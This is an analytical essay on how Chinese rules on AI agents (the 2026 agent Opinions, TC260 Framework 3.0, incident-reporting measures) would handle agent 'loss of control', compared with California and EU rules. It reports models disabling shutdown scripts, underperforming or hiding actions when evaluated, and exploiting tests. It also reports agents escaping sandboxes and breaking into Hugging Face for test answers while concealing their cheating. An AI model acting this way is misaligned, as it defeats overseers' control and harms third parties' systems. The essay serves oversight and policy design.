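"Loss of control" took on a more everyday meaning on 8 May 2026, when the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the National Development and Reform Commission and MIIT issued Implementation Opinions on AI agents. They identified a risk that Channel NewsAsia translates as "operational loss of control". In the CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official traced the risk to agents' high autonomy and extensive permissions, and listed it beside privacy leaks and unauthorised actions. Even a fairly simple agent can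 be out of control in this sense. For example, a travel assistant could misread a failed payment and book the same flight 40 times while the customer is asleep.

The CAC official did not define the term. Chinese lawyers writing on Mondaq offer a stricter definition, based partly on a list of agent risks by OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. They count an agent as out of control when it departs from its function and authority and its harmful behaviour is persistent, covert, self-replicating or destructive. One of their examples is an agent that reads a malicious web page and keeps sending out sensitive files after somebody has removed the page. Another is an agent that deletes a company's backups to cut costs. A single wrong answer would not qualify, and the 40 flight bookings might not either, if they stopped as soon as the customer woke up.

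TC260 went into more detail in September 2026, in Framework 3.0. A box on unexpected autonomous behaviour describes models that changed or disabled the shutdown script and kept running after a user ordered a shutdown. Other models lowered their performance or concealed earlier actions once they detected an evaluation. Others exploited weaknesses in a test environment to improve their scores, broke out of isolation and intruded into real systems outside. TC260 attributes these cases to industry reports and names no company or model. The cases prove that the behaviour is possible, but an official cannot tell from them how common it is or whether Chinese models are prone to it.

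Framework 3.0 keeps all these meanings but puts them under different categories of risk. TC260 classes resistance to shutdown and deception of evaluators as inherent flaws of models, an agent starting a cyberattack in pursuit of a legitimate task as a risk of application, and escape from human control in general as a secondary effect of AI on society. These categories suggest who should look for each risk. A developer can test a model for deception before release, and a company can monitor what its agents do on a network. Nobody in particular is in a position to watch for a takeover, so any early sign of one would have to come from those developers and companies.

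On 1 September 2026 Wang Lihong, a senior CAC official, called for particular vigilance over frontier models that bypass sandboxes (isolated test environments), get around safety boundaries and attack real production systems, according to Channel NewsAsia. This closely matches what OpenAI's agents had done to Hugging Face in July. Two weeks later foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for prompt safeguards to keep AI from "getting out of control", ETV Bharat reported.

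### What the agent Opinions ask for

The agent Opinions are mostly about promoting agents. Safety is one of four areas in the summary on the government's English website, gov.cn. The others are technical foundations, applications and the industry's wider development. The departments chose 19 typical scenarios for applications.

The best-known demand is that developers improve their ability to discover, intervene in, block and recover from improper agent behaviour. Channel NewsAsia and NDTV, which carried versions of the same Reuters article, both presented it as a requirement. In the translation by Sinocism, a newsletter on China, the departments want the industry to strengthen these four abilities by developing software tools that detect abnormal behaviour and manipulated inputs. That passage sets no performance level or deadline.

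Still, the four verbs are a sensible sequence for responding to an agent that oversteps. Suppose an office agent is about to delete a live order database. The company discovers the problem by comparing each command with what the agent is allowed to do. It intervenes by pausing the agent and asking a person, and it blocks the agent by cutting off its credentials or network access. To recover, it needs a backup that the agent could not reach. A deletion takes seconds, so a company that learns of it from customers' complaints can only try to recover the data. Intervention therefore has to be automatic for irreversible actions.

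Under the Opinions, users should also know about an agent's autonomous decisions and keep the final decision. This is easy to arrange for a purchase or a contract, but it cannot work for every step, because an agent may act faster than a person can read. If an agent makes 400 tool calls an hour and a careful check takes 15 seconds, an hour of its work needs 100 minutes of checking. Reviewers with that workload soon approve everything. In the second part of their commentary, the Mondaq lawyers recommend that companies regularly audit whether human approval is still effective, so that staff don't just click "confirm". For high-risk and irreversible actions, they recommend advance approval, a second reviewer or manual execution.

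According to the lawyers, the Opinions also propose a registration platform for agents, firmer control of agents' behaviour, supply-chain security, and management by category and grade. During the OpenClaw alerts, the state had no list of the people who had installed the agent, and a register could fill that gap. It would help less if it covered only commercial products, because many of those people had installed OpenClaw themselves.

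### Whether the Opinions bind anyone

The agent Opinions are almost certainly not enforceable, although some English summaries describe them as enforceable from 15 July 2026. The Mondaq lawyers call them a policy document, the government's English summary calls them guidelines, and the CAC calls them a measure to carry out the "AI+" Opinions, which are themselves a policy document. The date probably comes from the Interim Measures on human-like interactive services, which are binding and took effect on 15 July. A regulator could not fine a company merely for falling short of the agent Opinions.

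The Opinions matter more as a sign of what officials will write next. The CAC official presented them in the context of the Politburo call and quoted Xi's three systems in full. The departments also support mandatory standards for agents in healthcare, transport, the media and public security, so companies in those fields have the most reason to expect binding rules.

Courts can act under existing law. The Mondaq lawyers describe an unfair-competition case at the Guangzhou Internet Court over an open-source chatbot that could read and operate other companies' apps. In an interim order, the court told the defendant to stop offering the software through any channel, stop using low-level system permissions to get around the other platform's defences, and delete guides on evading them. It did not accept that open-source or non-profit software was automatically exempt. In the lawyers' reading,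 an agent needs permission from both the user and the app it operates.

Such an order can stop an agent's distribution, and by the same reasoning a developer could not excuse an intrusion by citing the user's consent. But a company has to identify the agent and go to court first, and the order doesn't affect copies people have already downloaded.

### How Framework 3.0 would manage an agent

The most practical official advice is in an appendix to Framework 3.0 on managing agent risks. OhmyNews compares it to a personnel system, in which an agent goes through hiring, delegation, sign-off and departure:

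- Each agent gets a unique identity, so that the company can trace an action to the agent responsible.
- It gets only the permissions that its task needs, a rule known as least privilege.
- A person approves high-risk operations.
- When the company retires the agent, it revokes the agent's credentials and clears away any processes still running.

The retirement of agents is easy to overlook, but an agent that a company no longer uses may still have a working password to the payroll system, with nobody monitoring it. The rules on identity and permissions would also prevent many ordinary accidents, such as an office agent deleting a database it never needed access to.

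The four rules are weaker against an agent that breaks in. An agent using another user's password appears in the logs under that user's identity, and one that exploits a software flaw can gain permissions nobody granted. TC260 recognises part of this problem, listing stolen credentials and forged identities among the risks of agents. The rules therefore need to be combined with isolation and monitoring that the agent cannot alter.

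The appendix is voluntary, like the rest of the Framework. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at China University of Political Science and Law, told the state broadcaster CCTV that regulators can still use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). China has also published an identity standard for agents, GB/Z 185-2026. It is also voluntary, since the prefix GB/Z marks a technical guidance document.

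Companies still depend on guidance written for chatbots to handle agent emergencies. The Mondaq lawyers want firms to have a separate response procedure for agents, covering unauthorised actions, wrong transactions and failures that spread between agents. They suggest modelling it on TC260's 2025 guideline for generative AI services. The guideline's phases would carry over well enough, but its typical remedies, such as blocking an answer, would not stop an agent that has already logged in to another system.

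### The planned mandatory standard

As of September 2026, China was drafting a mandatory national standard for the safety of AI agents, according to Channel NewsAsia. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Once in force, the standard would make safety a condition of offering an agent on the Chinese market.

Voluntary standards already exist, such as T/SIA 065-2025 on the safety of agents' behaviour, which the China Software Industry Association issued on 10 October 2025 with immediate effect. An association's standard binds only those who choose it or accept it in a contract. The drafters of the mandatory standard could draw on T/SIA 065-2025.

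A mandatory standard may still miss the events that Wang warned about. Such standards normally apply to products and services that companies offer to others, but OpenAI's agents were being tested. To cover such cases, a standard would have to regulate how developers isolate and monitor models before release. A general AI law could do this more directly. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to China Policy's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In August, foreign ministry official Sun Xiaobo told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating its research on a broader law, NDTV reported.

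Officials can sometimes delay a release before a rule is finished. In 2023, Chinese companies held back their chatbots for months while the CAC completed the Interim Measures for generative AI services, according to Channel NewsAsia. The CAC could probably get a similar delay for a risky agent, but not for a model that a company only tests or uses internally.

### If the Hugging Face intrusion had begun in China

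On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face to get the answers to an internal test, according to TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue*. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the following month. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly looking for information on how the test was scored, rather than the answers. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI reviewed the event in its first thematic brief on 21 September. According to the Chinese news portal Sina, the panel described agents that broke isolation, deceived evaluators and tried to cover up their cheating.

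OpenAI was slow to learn that its own agents were probably responsible for the attack on Hugging Face. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. OpenAI found out only on 20 July, according to its technical report of August 2026. By then, Hugging Face had known about the attack for at least four days.

If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer and the victim had been a Chinese model-sharing platform, the victim would probably still have been the first to notice. The CAC would have had no filing to consult, because the agents were being tested and were not part of a public service. CNCERT/CC might have detected hostile traffic, but it is hard to distinguish an agent from a human hacker by network traffic.

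The developer could have noticed sooner if it had monitored the test properly, because any outgoing connection from an isolated environment is a warning sign. The Mondaq lawyers recommend that companies watch for abnormal tool calls, the volume of data sent outside, repeated failures and attempts to exceed permissions. Chinese law requires only general network monitoring and six months of logs, though the logs would at least help after an incident. According to the Anadolu Agency, Anthropic reported nine days after OpenAI's disclosure that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in evaluations going back to April. Six months of logs would cover a delay of that length.

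The Chinese platform would have suffered a cybersecurity incident, since an intruder had harmed its network. The incident's grade would depend on the damage, not on whether the 700 agents had acted without permission. If the agents took only test material and the clean-up cost 2 million yuan, the incident would be graded "general" under the CAC's draft figures, and the platform would not have to report it under the Reporting Measures. If the direct loss reached 6 million yuan, or the agents copied the personal information of a million users, the incident would be "relatively major", and the platform would have to report it within four hours of becoming aware of it. A platform that counted as critical information infrastructure would have one hour.

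The platform's report would describe a cyberattack by an unknown party. Officials would look for a criminal or a foreign state. They would not learn that an AI developer had lost control of its agents unless investigators traced the attack or the developer came forward.

It is less certain that the developer would have to report the incident. The legal definition of an incident doesn't specify whose network must be harmed, so the CAC could argue that the developer knew of a reportable incident and had to report it. The developer could reply that the duty belongs to the operator of the damaged network, and that its own servers had worked normally. The CAC would have the better case if the agents had also damaged the developer's systems while escaping. In practice, the developer would have strong reasons to report, because the police would be investigating and the law sets lighter penalties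 for voluntary reporting and heavier ones for concealment.

Even if the duty applies, the four-hour deadline only limits how long a company can keep quiet after it realises what has happened, and doesn't make the company look for incidents. A developer that realised on 20 July, as OpenAI did, could meet the deadline by reporting that afternoon, nine days after the attack began.

Once the authorities knew the source, stopping the agents would be comparatively easy. The CAC could order the developer to shut down the test, and telecoms authorities could have carriers block the addresses involved. This assumes the agents were still running on the developer's servers. If they had copied themselves to machines elsewhere, responders would have much the same problem as with an open-weight model, whose copies nobody can recall.

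The public warning would probably come too late. TC260 cautions in Framework 3.0 that autonomous attacks by agents could, in severe cases, cause large-scale cybersecurity incidents without any warning. Issuing a warning on the four-colour scale depends on some sign that an incident is coming, and in this case the best sign would be a log in one company's test environment.

### If the escape had stayed in the laboratory

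Channel NewsAsia's account of Kimi K3's bypass of the British sandbox in August 2026 mentions no damage to anyone else's system. It doesn't make clear whether the evaluators had asked the model to attempt the bypass. If they had, the bypass was the result of a capability test, and the model was arguably following instructions. If they hadn't, it was closer to loss of control, even though the evaluators could presumably switch the model off. A developer would have to record the model's instructions to distinguish the two cases, because the log of commands could be the same in both.

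Britain's government learned of the bypass because its own institute ran the test. China also has state-linked evaluators, such as CAICT, which could notice a similar escape. But the compulsory pre-launch assessment doesn't test how a model behaves as an agent, so an evaluator would be watching only by chance. If the escape happened in a company's own laboratory, only its staff would know.

Suppose a model at a Chinese developer escapes its sandbox and reaches a second machine in the same building, and an engineer disconnects it within ten minutes. Like other near misses, this would probably not count as an incident, or at most as a general one, so no deadline would apply.

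The rules on software flaws might apply to the sandbox. If the model got out through a flaw in a commercial program, the program's maker would have to fix and report the flaw once it learned of it. The report would help other users of that program, but the maker would not have to disclose that an AI model had found the flaw and used it without permission, which is what the CAC would most want to know.

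The duties in both test cases, and in a version of the July attack with a foreign victim, compare as follows:

| Event at a Chinese developer | Who would probably notice first | Who must report | Grade | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents break into another Chinese company's system | The victim | The victim, if the damage is large enough; the developer's duty is arguable | Depends on losses, outages and people affected | 4 hours from awareness, or 1 hour for critical information infrastructure |
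| Agents break into a foreign company's system | The victim | Unclear, because the harm falls outside China | Possibly none | None that is certain |
| A model leaves its sandbox but stays on the developer's machines | The developer's staff | Nobody, on the likeliest reading | None, or general | None |

Developers run these tests to find weaknesses, and might run fewer or easier ones if they had to report every such escape to the government. The CAC could instead require a report only when a model crosses a boundary its developer meant to keep closed, except in a test of whether it could. That is much easier to judge than whether an agent's behaviour was generally dangerous. A short confidential notice would be a small burden on the developer, and the CAC could then ask other laboratories whether they used the same kind of sandbox.

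### What California and the European Union require

California's SB 53 lists loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of frontier models must report to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. But loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would apparently not have counted, since no deaths or injuries have been reported.

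Another category in SB 53 fits better. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The deception must show a materially greater risk of catastrophe and must occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour. The July agents might qualify, because they were being tested on hacking skill rather than honesty. A model that escaped inside a laboratory and hid it might also qualify, though a developer could dispute whether the risk of catastrophe had materially increased.

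In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control among the four risks that developers of the most advanced models must always assess. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act itself requires these developers to report serious incidents. Under the code, a developer sends a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, which expressly includes a model copying its own parameters to the outside, and within two days if an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. An escape without damage would probably not count as a serious incident, but the developer would still have to address loss of control in the model's safety report to the EU's AI Office.

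China has the shortest reporting deadlines, set in hours where California and the EU allow days. California and the EU are better at making the developer responsible for what its model did. After an attack like July's, it would be useful to have both an early report from the victim, within four hours, and a fuller one from the developer explaining the cause. China has the legal means to require both, but only the victim's is clearly mandatory.

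### When the agent and the victim are in different countries

If a Chinese developer's agents broke into an American company, Chinese incident rules might not apply, since they require negative effects, presumably on China. American officials would know about the attack but have no power over the developer, and the CAC, which would have that power, might not know about the attack.

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Xi and Donald Trump, the United States announced a channel between the two governments for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement the next day, according to The Express Tribune. The United States planned to hold the next exchange by November.

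In a case like July's, the channel would be useful only if officials could ask questions through it before they were sure of the answers. American officials might know the addresses an attack came from and ask whether a Chinese laboratory was running a test there. The CAC could then order the laboratory to check its logs and stop the agents within hours. If American officials waited until they could prove who was responsible, the attack would be over long before they asked.

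Both sides also need to agree on what counts as an AI incident. A channel limited to attacks that cause serious damage would leave out the contained escapes. Reporting those escapes would also depend on domestic rules, because the Chinese government could not pass on an escape that its own developers had never reported.

Trust is the other difficulty. Eleven days before the announcement, a China Daily editorial described American AI leaders' appeals to slow development as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, Channel NewsAsia reported. A warning from Washington that a Chinese model was out of control could meet the same suspicion. Such a warning would also show Beijing what American agencies can see on Chinese networks, so Washington might hesitate to send one during an attack.
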